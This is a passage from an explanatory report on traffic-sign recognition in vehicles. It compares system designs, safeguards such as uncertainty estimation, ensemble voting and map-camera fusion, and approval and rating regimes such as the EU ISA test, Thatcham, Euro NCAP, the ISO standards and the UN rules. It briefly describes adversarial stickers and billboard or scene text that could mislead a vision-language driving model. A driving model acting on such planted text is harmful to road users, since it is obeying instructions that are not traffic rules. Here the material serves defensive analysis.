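A simple rule can reject a speed limit of 110 mph in Britain, and software can compare a sign with the map, but both checks require some part of the system to output the sign or limit it read. If the system outputs only a trajectory, a separate monitor can still stop the car from hitting an obstacle the monitor detects, but it cannot tell whether the car is speeding unless it gets the limit from another source.

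Labels also help after an accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash could list each class that Uber's software had assigned to the pedestrian, and Uber could then change the rule that discarded her earlier positions. With a pure end-to-end model, the investigators might have had only the sensor data and the resulting trajectory. Engineers could retrain such a model on similar scenes, but they would find it harder to show that they had removed the cause. Ullrich and colleagues likewise argue that single-network designs worsen existing concerns about safety and explainability, because these designs lack layers that engineers can validate and interpret separately.

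Adding a sign label as an extra output solves only part of this problem. If the trajectory doesn't depend on that output, the display could show "50" while the car drives as though the limit were 80, and correcting the label wouldn't change how the car drives. Engineers can test for this by changing the label and checking whether the trajectory changes, as Smirnova and colleagues did when they removed the signs' identities.

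Modular systems have a related weakness. Ullrich and colleagues note that prediction and planning increasingly influence each other in both directions. Together they may then produce bad driving even when every value passed between them is acceptable on its own. Checking each module separately would not reveal such a fault, though readable labels would help engineers trace it.

### Models that read text in the scene

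Vision-language models can use information that ordinary sign classifiers lose. In *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, Vanhoucke shows one answering whether a driver may park in a particular place at 4 p.m. on a Wednesday. A model with this ability could also read a plate, mounted under a speed-limit sign, that restricts the limit to lorries or school hours.

The same ability exposes the car to more kinds of error. A classifier with 43 classes can only confuse a sign with one of the other 42. A model that can read any text may also respond to words on billboards, vans, shopfronts or handwritten notices, whether or not they apply to traffic. Someone could place such text deliberately, but ordinary advertising might also cause an error. Developers cannot list every possible confusion in advance, so they cannot rate how harmful each one would be.

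Some of these models also receive instructions as text. EMMA, for example, takes a command such as "turn left" together with the camera images. The model then has to distinguish the command from words that appear in the scene. A modular system represents a billboard to its planner only as one of the objects or signs on a fixed list, which limits how the billboard's text can affect the plan.

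## What can stop a wrong label from becoming a wrong action?

Engineers can add safeguards at every stage between the camera and the brakes. Each catches only some errors, and most have a drawback, such as making the car ignore a correct sign or hold up the traffic behind it.

### Checking the image

The first safeguard is to detect images that the classifier is likely to misread. Groß and colleagues do this with an uncertainty wrapper, a program that estimates the chance of a wrong label. It is designed to check whether the car is within the classifier's intended scope. For example, satellite positioning may show that a car with a classifier for German signs has crossed into Poland. The wrapper also accounts for conditions that make images harder to read, such as rain, darkness or dirt on the lens.

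Estimating the error is more useful than rejecting every poor image, because later stages of the software can use the estimate to choose a response. Rejection would replace wrong labels with missed signs. In heavy rain, the car might then get no new speed limits just when it needs more distance to stop.

Telling a real sign from a picture of one is harder. Evtimov and colleagues argue that a car should reject painted, printed or projected pictures of signs. But large public datasets do not label these separately from real objects, so developers have few examples for training a network to distinguish them. In the products the team examined, the checks on inputs were less robust than the models that used those inputs.

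The team also noticed that altered objects in video misled a network in some frames but not others, and suggested treating unstable predictions as a possible sign of an attack. This check would miss mud that causes the same misreading in every frame, and a flickering electronic sign could trigger it without any attack.

### Training on altered signs

Developers can make the classifier harder to mislead by adding correctly labeled images of altered signs to its training data. This method, called adversarial training, works best against alterations similar to those in the training data. In the study of simulated wear described earlier, retrained classifiers still misread about half or more of the signs with newly selected damage.

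*A Hybrid Defense Method against Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers* (Khan, Chowdhury and Khan, 2022) combines random cropping and resizing of the image, a vote among several networks and a text-recognition program that reads the sign. The combined system averaged 99% accuracy on unaltered images and 88% on attacked ones, so attacks still raised the error rate from about 1% to 12%.

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. For an image *x* and a classifier *h*, it has this form:

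*h*(*x* + *δ*) = *h*(*x*) for every change *δ* no larger than *ε*

The limit *ε* might be the largest permitted change to any pixel. The guarantee only means that the label stays the same, whether that label is right or wrong. It doesn't cover a sticker, which changes some pixels by much more than *ε*, or a sign that the detector never finds. Evtimov and colleagues add that most realistic attackers can't make tiny changes to a car's camera images and have no reason to limit themselves to small changes.

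Retraining can also disturb later stages. The same team found that the code after a model often depends on a certain pattern in the model's outputs, which delays updates. For example, if a new sign classifier gives generally lower scores, a confidence threshold chosen for the old one will reject more correct labels. The team recommends keeping the classifier unchanged and adding separate checks around it, which developers can update faster.

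### Letting several networks vote

A car can run several classifiers and combine their outputs. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* tests this with AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, the three networks compared earlier. The researchers trained each network separately on the same images from the German benchmark. They used half of the benchmark's test images to set each network's voting weight and the other half to compare voting methods.

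A network's weight is inversely proportional to its risk score *r*, which is its average severity score per image:

*w*ᵢ = (1/*r*ᵢ) / (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + 1/*r*₃)

This gave AlexNet a weight of 0.126, VGG16 0.301 and EfficientNetB0 0.573. In weighted soft voting, the software multiplies each network's probabilities by its weight, adds the results for each sign and chooses the sign with the highest total.

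Suppose the networks are given a 20 sign that could pass for a 70. AlexNet gives "70" a probability of 0.9, VGG16 gives it 0.6 and EfficientNetB0 gives it 0.1, and each gives the rest to "20". A majority vote would choose 70. Weighted soft voting chooses 20, because the weighted total is 0.65 for 20 and 0.35 for 70.

The researchers later repeated the comparison after dividing the test images in a different way.

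| Method | First division: accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors | Second division: accuracy | Serious errors | Minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB0 alone | 98.13% | 17 | 27 | 98.16% | 16 | 25 |
| Majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 56 | 97.89% | 16 | 60 |
| Soft vote, equal weights | 98.32% | 14 | 47 | 98.34% | 15 | 52 |
| Soft vote, safety weights | 98.40% | 11 | 24 | 98.35% | 14 | 28 |

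Weighted soft voting removed six of the best network's 17 serious errors in the first comparison, but only two of 16 in the second, where it also added three minor errors. These numbers are small and the two comparisons share many images, so the evidence of an improvement is weak. A majority vote was less accurate than EfficientNetB0 alone, because two weaker networks can outvote a better one. When all three networks disagreed, the researchers used the answer from AlexNet, the least accurate network.

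Voting helped more when the researchers attacked the images with small changes calculated to mislead the networks. In one of the stronger attacks, the accuracy of EfficientNetB0, the best network, fell to 55.5% and it made 118 serious errors. Weighted soft voting made only 48 serious errors, but its accuracy was 62.2%, so it still misread more than a third of the signs. The paper compares voting with AlexNet, which made 539 serious errors, and this makes the benefit look much larger than a comparison with EfficientNetB0 would.

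### Errors with a common cause

If two independent readers each misread 1% of signs, they are both wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01% of signs. In practice, one cause can often mislead both readers. This is a common-cause failure. If *p* is each reader's error rate and *β* is the share of its errors that come from a common cause, then:

P(both wrong) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

If two readers each misread 1% of signs and a tenth of those errors share a cause, the shared cause makes both wrong on 0.1% of signs. Their other errors coincide on about 0.008%. Both readers are then wrong on about 0.11% of signs, 11 times as many as if all their errors were independent. Adding a third reader with the same weakness barely helps, because all three are still wrong on at least 0.1% of signs.

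The three networks in the N-version study tended to make errors on the same images. Majority voting gave the wrong answer on 134 of the 6,315 images in the first comparison, which can happen only if at least two networks are wrong. If the errors had been independent, at least two networks would have been wrong on about 19 images. The networks had different designs but used the same training and test images. A second camera or a map may therefore add more protection than another network processing the same image.

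The drawback of requiring two readers to agree is that the car must handle their disagreements. If their errors are independent, exactly one of the two is wrong on about 2% of signs, so a car that passes 50 signs a day would face about one disagreement a day.

### Rejecting impossible speed limits

A simple filter can check the classifier's label against a list of the country's legal speed limits. *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) reports that the impossible limits in Thatcham's British test included multiple readings of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham recommends filtering out such values because they can cause harsh braking or acceleration when the system controls the car's speed.

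A filter that rejects any speed that isn't a legal limit would have kept the BMW from trying to reach 110 mph in an Essex village. It would not catch a 20 mph sign misread as 70, because both are legal limits in Britain. The filter also needs the correct country. Just after crossing from Northern Ireland into the Republic, a car still using UK limits would take a correctly read 100 km/h sign to mean 100 mph and reject it.

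A rejected reading still leaves the car without the correct limit. Suppose a car leaves a 70 mph road and misreads the 30 sign at the edge of a village as 80. The filter rejects 80, but if the software keeps the last valid limit, the car still uses 70 in the village. It would be safer to hide the old limit and stop the cruise control from accelerating until the car finds another sign or a map entry.

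Developers could also make the software reject large jumps in the speed limit, such as the increase from 35 to 85 mph in McAfee's experiment. However, a strict rule would also reject correct readings on a slip road, where the limit can rise from 30 to 70 mph at a single sign.

### When the map and the camera disagree

Researchers have long tried to combine the camera's readings with map data, as the title of *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) indicates. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) explained the main advantage. The map can supply the speed limit when another vehicle hides the sign, and the camera can read a temporary limit that is missing from the map.

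When the map and the camera give different speed limits, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. It can use the map's limit, the camera's limit or the lower of the two. The table compares these rules in five invented situations, with limits in km/h.

| Situation | Prefer the map | Prefer the camera | Take the lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks have a limit of 50, but the map says 100 | 100, too fast | 50, correct | 50, correct |
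| On a 100 road, the camera reads a 30 sign meant for a service road | 100, correct | 30, too slow | 30, too slow |
| The camera misreads a 30 sign as 80 | 30, correct | 80, too fast | 30, correct |
| The limit has risen from 50 to 80, but the map is old | 50, too slow | 80, correct | 50, too slow |
| The limit has fallen from 80 to 50, the map is old and a tree hides the sign | 80, too fast | 80, too fast | 80, too fast |

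Taking the lower limit prevents speeding in the first four situations, but it makes the car needlessly slow in two of them. Nothing helps in the last situation, where the camera has no reading and the map is wrong.

Instead of a fixed rule, the software can calculate which source is more likely to be right. Assume that where the map says 120, the true limit is 120 in 98% of cases and 80 in the other 2%, mostly because of roadworks. The camera reads a real 80 correctly 95% of the time and misreads a 120 as an 80 5% of the time. If the camera reports 80, Bayes' rule gives these odds that the limit really is 80:

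(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.39

The probability that the limit is really 80 is about 28%, so the map is probably right. If the camera misreads only 0.5% of signs showing 120, that probability rises to about 80%. Other evidence can matter as much as the camera's accuracy. If the car also sees traffic cones, and limits of 80 and 120 are equally likely where there are cones, then 80 is about 95% likely even with the less accurate camera. A system that ignores the cones would be most likely to choose the wrong limit at roadworks, where workers may be standing close to the traffic.

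Frequent updates reduce the problem. In its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, gives more points to cars that stream speed-limit data while driving than to cars that download it at least every three months. But streaming cannot supply a temporary limit that nobody has reported, which can happen when a roadworks sign goes up overnight.

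Position errors are another weakness. *ISA²* (2018) gives the example of a car that may be on a motorway or on the service road beside it, where the limit is much lower. Satellite positioning may be too imprecise to show which road the car is on. If the camera also reads a sign on the wrong road, the map and camera would agree on a wrong limit. They can also share errors if the map's limits come from cars that recorded signs with the same recognition software.

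### Telling later stages how reliable a label is

If the software cannot remove an error, it can still give the planner an estimate of how likely the label is to be wrong. This works only if the classifier's confidence scores are calibrated, so that about 900 of every 1,000 labels with a score of 0.9 are correct. If only 700 are correct, the classifier is overconfident, and a planner that relies on the score will use an error rate of 10% when the actual rate is 30%.

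Calibration alone does not make a confidence score useful to the planner. A classifier that is right 92% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every label a score of 0.92, but the planner could not use that score to distinguish a clear sign from a muddy one.

The uncertainty wrapper is designed to make this distinction. Its decision tree sorts readings into groups with similar conditions, such as clear images whose earlier frames agree. For each group, the wrapper counts the errors on separate calibration images and calculates an upper limit for the true error rate, with 99.9% confidence.

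In tests, the classifier misread 7.89% of single images. Majority voting across frames reduced this to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth frame, when the sign also appeared larger. The researchers then compared ways of estimating the chance that the voted label was wrong. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimated chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for a correct label). A lower score is better. They also measured how much of the score came from underestimating the chance of an error.

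| How the software estimates the error | Brier score | Part due to overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the estimates from all frames | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Use the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Use the highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Wrapper that examines the series of frames | 0.0356 | 0 |

The wrapper estimated the chance of error at no more than 0.72% for 65.9% of cases. The remaining third must therefore have contained most of the errors, at a rate of around 15%. A planner could act normally on the first group and cautiously on the second, but it would then have to be cautious in about a third of cases.

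These figures depend on simulated faults, which may not match real weather and dirt. The calibration images came from only 392 original approaches, each reused 28 times with different simulated conditions, so the images were far from independent and the 99.9% confidence level may be too optimistic. The team also left out the scope check and tested only images within the intended scope.

Newer work applies similar ideas to other tasks. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), a system that recognises the hand signals of Chinese traffic police, issues a command only when its calibrated confidence and recent readings satisfy a preset rule. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, tested on a pedestrian crossing scenario, that uses camera images to check whether safety rules hold over time. The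 monitor calculates statistically guaranteed margins of error from calibration examples. Such guarantees generally require new images to resemble those examples, so they may fail in a new country or with a new camera.

### How a planner can use uncertainty

*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tests whether information about uncertain labels improves driving, though for road users rather than signs. For example, a distant figure might have a 60% chance of being a cyclist and a 40% chance of being a pedestrian, and the two would probably move differently.

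The researchers compared HAICU and Trajectron++, two programs that predict where other road users will go. They have nearly the same design, except that only HAICU can use the full list of class probabilities. Both passed their predictions to the same planner. The researchers also tested a simple method that assumes each road user keeps its current speed and direction. The tests were closed-loop simulations on nuPlan, a public benchmark for planners, with plans covering either 3 or 8 seconds.

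| Prediction method | Driving score, 3 seconds | Driving score, 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Constant speed and direction | 0.70 | 0.72 |

HAICU had the highest score in both tests. With 3-second plans, its lead over the simple method was only 0.02, less than the statistical uncertainty of 0.04 to 0.05 in each score. With 8-second plans, the lead was 0.07, larger than the uncertainty in either score, but it could still be partly due to chance. HAICU's 8-second plans also kept a larger safety margin than Trajectron++'s, averaging 2.5 seconds to a possible collision instead of 1.2. With 3-second plans, HAICU made less progress along the route.

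It is unclear whether information about uncertain classes caused the improvement. HAICU was trained on data with class probabilities, but nuPlan does not supply them, so HAICU could not use them during the driving tests. Its calibration error on nuPlan, by the study's standard measure, was also no lower than that of Trajectron++. The researchers attribute HAICU's better driving to the higher probability it gave to the movements that occurred.

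They then tested what happens when the predictions express too much or too little uncertainty. The planner keeps the car out of the area where another vehicle is likely to be. If the uncertainty in that vehicle's position has a standard deviation of *σ* in every direction, a circle that contains its centre with 95% probability has a radius of about 2.45*σ*. When *σ* is 1 metre, the radius is about 2.45 metres, and the planner must add room for the size of both vehicles. Multiplying the variance (*σ*²) by four doubles the radius to 4.9 metres, which could make the car avoid an entire neighbouring lane.

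With HAICU, the driving score was 0.73 at the original variance, 0.77 at a third of it and 0.64 at five times it. Reducing the variance to a quarter increased progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut the average time to a possible collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. With Trajectron++, the score ranged from 0.43 to 0.58, with no steady pattern. Small differences may be due to chance, but the results suggest that exaggerated uncertainty can make a planner worse. A car that slowed for every slight chance of a 30 sign would have the same problem.

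### Requiring more evidence to speed up

Developers can also limit what the car does with an uncertain label, for example by requiring stronger evidence to raise the speed than to lower it. Suppose a sign reads either 60 or 120, and the classifier confuses the two in 20% of independent readings. The software waits until one limit leads by a set number of readings. Four readings of 60 and one of 120, for example, give 60 a lead of three.

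Let *a* be the lead required to adopt 60 and *b* the lead required to adopt 120, and let *r* = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The chances of a wrong decision are:

P(adopting 60 at a 120 sign) = (*r*ᵃ − *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ) / (1 − *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ)

P(adopting 120 at a 60 sign) = (*r*ᵇ − *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ) / (1 − *r*ᵃ⁺ᵇ)

| Lead required for 60 | Lead required for 120 | Needless slowing at a 120 sign | Dangerous acceleration at a 60 sign |
|---|---|---|---|
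| 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 5 | 25% | 0.07% |

If both signs are equally common, moving from the first row to the second is worthwhile only if a false acceleration is at least four times as harmful as a needless slowdown. Moving from the second row to the third is worthwhile only if it is at least 64 times as harmful. The rule also fails if the same mud causes the same error in every reading, so for large increases in speed, the software could also require the reading to match the map.

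The software can also cap acceleration after the car reads a higher limit. If a car misreads a 20 km/h limit as 70 and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches about 42 km/h after 3 seconds. At 0.5 metres per second squared, it reaches only 25 km/h, and the driver or a later reading has more time to correct the mistake. The same cap would be dangerous on a motorway slip road. Going from 50 to 110 km/h would take about 740 metres instead of 185, so the car might join fast traffic too slowly.

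### Asking a person or stopping

In a car with a driver, the software can suggest a new limit and wait for the driver to confirm it. Euro NCAP accepts this design and also accepts software that adopts the limit automatically. With either design, the driver must be able to exceed the set speed with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator harder. The car must also handle limits that depend on conditions, such as rain. If it can't work out whether such a limit applies, it must tell the driver that the limit exists and show the ordinary limit too.

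If the car asked the driver to confirm each new speed limit, most drivers would probably reject 110 mph in a village. They would be less likely to catch a plausible error, such as 50 instead of 40, and after confirming dozens of correct limits they might start pressing the button without looking.

A driverless car has to slow down, stop or contact a remote assistant. Slowing gives the camera more time to read the sign, but it can surprise the driver behind. Stopping protects people ahead of the car, but it blocks the lane and may be more dangerous than continuing slowly, especially on a motorway.

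The staff time and traffic delay caused by requests for help depend mainly on how often the car's reading of a sign is uncertain. If 100,000 cars each pass 50 signs a day and stop to request help at one sign in 1,000, they make 5,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds per answer, assistants spend about 42 hours a day answering. On a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, five vehicles arrive behind the stopped car during each wait, so the fleet delays about 25,000 vehicles a day. If the cars requested help as often as the uncertainty wrapper flagged uncertainty on its deliberately degraded images, they would make 1.7 million requests a day and need about 14,000 hours of assistance.

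People also make mistakes, as the remote assistant did when a Waymo car sent a query about a school bus in Austin. A company could ask two assistants and let the car continue only if both agree it is safe. But both may make the same mistake if they see the same blurred picture, and each extra check keeps the car waiting longer.

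## How is sign recognition tested and approved?

An approval test can check the label, such as whether the dashboard shows the right speed limit, or the action, such as whether the car stops at the line. An authority can also examine the developer's safety argument, a documented case that the system is safe enough. European rules for speed-limit recognition focus on the label, while the newest rules for driverless cars rely mainly on the safety argument.

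### The EU test for intelligent speed assistance

The European Commission set out the approval tests for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in its 2021 regulation. A technical service, a testing organisation working for the approval authority, runs them.

One test uses at least three different signs that show a speed limit as a number. The technical service chooses and places the signs. The car's map must not contain their positions, because the test is meant to check that the car detects temporary signs, such as those at roadworks. The display must show the new limit no later than 2 seconds after the car passes the sign. At 130 km/h, the car covers 72 metres in that time. A similar test uses at least three signs that change the limit without stating the new one, such as a sign with a crossed-out number.

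The test conditions are favourable. The signs have to be undamaged, uncovered and correctly positioned, with only one in view at a time and nothing in front of it for at least a second. The test also excludes blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain and snow, so it leaves out most of the causes of error described earlier. Reading three signs correctly is also weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a system misreads one sign in five and its errors are independent, it still has a 51% chance of reading all three correctly. For the other signs on the EU's list, the manufacturer submits documents.

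A separate test measures accuracy over a drive of 400 km on public roads. Urban roads, country roads and motorways (or similar roads) must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is:

accuracy by distance = distance with the correct limit / total distance × 100%

The car must score at least 90% overall and at least 80% on each type of road. Testers may stop after 300 km if the score has stabilized. On this drive, the regulation only requires the car to adopt a new speed limit within a "reasonable distance" of where it starts, though press accounts often apply the two-second limit here also.

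A car can therefore pass after showing a wrong limit for 40 of the 400 km. If 100 km of the route is in towns, up to 20 km of the errors can occur there. Showing 40 instead of 50 lowers the score as much as showing 110 instead of 30. The manufacturer also helps agree the route in advance, so it could make sure its map is accurate on those roads. To guard against a system that works well only there, the manufacturer must document how it checked difficult situations and map quality across the EU.

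The regulation allows these errors because it treats ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and leaves the driver responsible for obeying the limit. ISA's speed control function can only hold the car's speed down, and the driver can override it by pressing the accelerator. If the car reads a 30 sign as 110, the function doesn't intervene. But manufacturers also connect the same reading to cruise control, which may then accelerate the car. An accuracy of 90% may be tolerable for a warning but far too low for a system that can raise the speed by itself.

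The regulation also states that a numerical sign on the road should take precedence over any other information in the car. In practice this often means preferring the camera to the map, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

Manufacturers must keep the system this accurate for at least 14 years after they build the car. They must also offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. From July 2024, approval authorities had to send the Commission figures every six months on how much drivers switched ISA off or exceeded the limit it had detected. These figures indicate whether drivers accept the system but not how accurate it is, since a driver may override a limit because it is wrong or because he is in a hurry.

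### Accuracy by distance and by limit change

Many wrong readings last only until the next sign or map entry corrects them, so they take up little of a long drive. If a 100 km route has 20 changes of speed limit and the car shows the wrong limit for 400 metres after five of them, it is wrong for 2 km. It therefore scores 98% by distance, even though it handled only 15 of the 20 changes (75%) correctly.

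In general, if the limit changes every *s* kilometres on average, the car gets a share *q* of the changes wrong, and each error lasts *ℓ* kilometres, then:

share of the distance with a wrong limit = *q* × *ℓ* / *s*

In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.02. The score is higher on a route with longer stretches between changes, even if the car reads signs no better. The distance score also gives little weight to the places where a correct limit is most useful. A car that enters a village at 80 km/h covers 400 metres in 18 seconds, and by then it may have passed the village school.

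Counting only limit changes ignores how far the car drives with the wrong limit. If the car gets one of 20 changes wrong on a 100 km route and keeps the wrong limit for 20 km, it scores 95% by change but 80% by distance.

### Thatcham's tests of three cars

In June 2026, Thatcham Research, which insurers fund, published results for three cars on both measures. Thatcham's testers spent more than three weeks driving just over 4,500 miles on many kinds of road, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Autocar reported that they ignored delays of up to two seconds.

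| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes | Average length of an error, compared with the distance between changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% | about a third |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% | about an eighth |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% | about a sixth |

The last column comes from the formula above and assumes that every error begins at a limit change. On that assumption, the MG made the most errors and took the longest to correct them. The Tesla made more errors than the BMW but corrected them sooner. Euro NCAP describes the hybrid version of the MG ZS as combining map data with the camera, so having both sources evidently doesn't guarantee a good result.

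Neither measure includes the size of an error. Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, while the BMW's wrong limits were much further from the real ones. So although the BMW scored best on both measures, it could be more dangerous than the Tesla if its cruise control adopted those limits.

The gap between the two measures is convincing because it follows from how they work. The percentages are less certain. Thatcham tested only three cars, although it says their systems represent 10% of those in new cars, and the press reports don't give the number of limit changes. Its British drives also didn't repeat the EU approval test. Auto Express' *Stop dangerous drivers with compulsory speed limiters in their cars* explains that the law requires ISA in the EU and Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain, where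 most new cars have it anyway.

Thatcham also has a stake in the subject, because it plans to use its results in a risk rating it produces for insurers, who benefit if cars have fewer crashes. The reports in Autocar and Auto Express include no reply from the three manufacturers or a regulator, so they lack the manufacturers' explanation for the errors.

Thatcham wants approval tests to measure accuracy at speed limit changes as well as over distance. Al-Ani suggested a minimum of 90% at limit changes, which only the BMW would have reached. He argues that drivers are more likely to switch off a system that makes more mistakes, and then lose its benefits on the roads where it works.

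### Consumer ratings

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol already uses both measures. It counts changes in the displayed limit as well as in the real one, so displaying a new limit where the real one hasn't changed also counts as an error. The display has to change within two seconds before or after the real limit does. The test route is at least 2,000 km long and passes through three to five countries. But at least 60% of it is on motorways or similar roads and no more than 10% is in towns, so a car can do well without reading many town signs correctly.

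A car earns two points if it has the speed limit right for more than 80% of the distance driven, and two more if it is accurate enough where the limit changes. The protocol prints the second threshold as "80 -10%", which apparently means 70%. Even the MG would pass both thresholds with its results from Thatcham's drives, although Thatcham may count limit changes differently from the protocol.

Euro NCAP also rates what a car does with the speed limit it detects. A car can earn eight points if its cruise control adopts that limit, or offers it to the driver, within five seconds. That is twice as many as it can earn for recognizing signs accurately on the road, though extra points for reading conditional and electronic limits narrow the difference. A manufacturer may still gain more points by connecting sign recognition to the cruise control than by making the recognition more accurate. Euro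 NCAP is a consumer rating, so a manufacturer can sell a car that scores badly.

In the United States, IIHS's draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) rates the display, the warnings and the settings in effect when the driver starts the car. The tests take place on a closed track, where drivers can exceed the posted limit without breaking the law. Track tests can show whether the warning works, but not how often the car misreads signs in ordinary traffic.

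### Three ISO documents for developers

Car developers also follow standards on how to look for dangers during design. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes three that apply when a car reads a 30 sign as 80.

The standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a memory error that changes a stored speed limit from 30 to 80 or a programming mistake that swaps two sign classes. The developer rates the danger by severity, exposure and controllability, then sets a safety goal for the whole vehicle, such as preventing unintended acceleration, and shows that the design detects or tolerates the relevant faults.

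ISO 21448 applies when every part works as designed but the network still misreads a muddy sign. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the displayed limit without looking at the road. Developers sort situations by whether they are dangerous and whether they are known. If they know that mud causes the misreading, they can improve the network or limit what the cruise control does with the network's output. They also have to use road tests and simulation to search for unknown dangerous situations until they can justify the remaining risk.

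The search can take an enormous amount of driving. If dangerous misreadings happen at random at an average rate of *λ* per kilometre, then:

P(none in *D* kilometres) = exp(−*λD*)

To be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous misreadings is below *λ* per kilometre, a developer needs to drive about 3/*λ* kilometres without one. For a rate of one in a million kilometres, that is 3 million kilometres. Completing the EU's 400 km drive without a dangerous misreading would show, with the same confidence, only that the rate was below one in 133 km. Repeating the same route adds little evidence, because misreadings tend to recur at the same signs.

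ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it specify what the training and test data must contain, look for gaps, test the trained model against its safety requirements and monitor it in use. For sign recognition, a developer might require pictures of worn signs, night scenes and the sign designs of every country where the car will be sold. Checking a collection like the German benchmark against that list would reveal its lack of night-time pictures.

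ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 all require a safety argument, but none sets a minimum accuracy for reading signs. Under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, developers start from the vehicle's actions and work back to the parts that could cause them. ISO/PAS 8800 focuses more on the label assigned to a sign, because it covers the model and its data.

### An early risk profile for traffic signs

Few published documents apply this kind of risk management specifically to traffic signs. An early one, *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023), applies the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) general framework for AI risks to cars that drive themselves at least part of the time. NIST hosts the document, but it is labeled a thesis and marked version 0.0, so it has much less authority than a standard.

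The profile recommends that one specialist keep a register of every known risk, with its likelihood, its impact and the person responsible. If data engineers find that the training images lack a neighbouring country's signs, they should report the gap to the specialist, and the company should tell drivers about it. Suppliers should report risks in the same way, which matters when the carmaker buys its camera and classifier from another company. The profile also lists people who vandalise or steal signs as adversaries.

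Carlton and Eshete also want companies to test in simulation and on real roads, check how the parts of the system interact, and withdraw a system whose risk exceeds what the company has agreed to accept. They ask what the car should do at each sign in a particular situation, which connects the sign's label to the car's action. But most of the profile concerns the developer's organisation and records, which provide material for a safety argument. It leaves the company to document the required performance and acceptable delay.

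The paper recommends that tests require more than a tenfold improvement over human performance, because 57% of respondents in its survey said they would not fully trust a self-driving car even if it performed ten times better than a human. This is weak evidence for the recommendation. Someone who distrusts a car that is ten times better may also distrust one that is a hundred times better, so the answers don't indicate how safe the car needs to be.

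### The UN rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One version is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, and the other is for a group of countries that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

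Under the proposal for the group that includes the United States, manufacturers must have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and present a safety case (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). After release, they must monitor the vehicles and report problems. UN News (2026) adds that auditors will check the safety management system and that simulators must meet strict credibility criteria.

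Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which summarizes the January draft, describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The law firm notes that the draft did not prescribe a single performance score. Japan's representative likewise told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs.

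A safety case for stop signs might claim that the car almost never fails to stop. The manufacturer might show that the camera misses one stop sign in 1,000 and that the map lacks one in 100. If these failures are independent, the camera and map will both miss one sign in 100,000. An auditor should then ask what could make both fail at the same sign. For example, a temporary stop sign at roadworks may be missing from the map and partly hidden by a digger, and the real rate at such signs could be far higher. The manufacturer would also need evidence that the car obeys the signs it recognises, since the planners in TrafficSignBench often disobeyed signs even when given perfect labels.

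A safety case can reveal dangers that a test of labels would miss. According to Waymo, its first school-bus recall concerned an error that occurred after the recognition stage, so those cars could have scored perfectly on a test that checked only recognition. However, the manufacturer chooses much of the evidence in a safety case, so the result depends on how well the authority can judge it. Two safety cases are also harder to compare than two percentage scores.

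Monitoring after release can correct a mistaken safety argument if companies report the right events. Draft guidance posted on GlobalAutoRegs lists "reportable occurrences" among its subjects. If companies had to report only crashes, the reports would miss a repeated fault that had not yet caused one.

The UN rules do not cover cars in which a human remains responsible for driving. The international motoring federation, FIA, warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that people can mistake advanced hands-free assistance for self-driving and pay less attention. These drivers may rely on a speed limit from a system that needed only 90% accuracy to pass.

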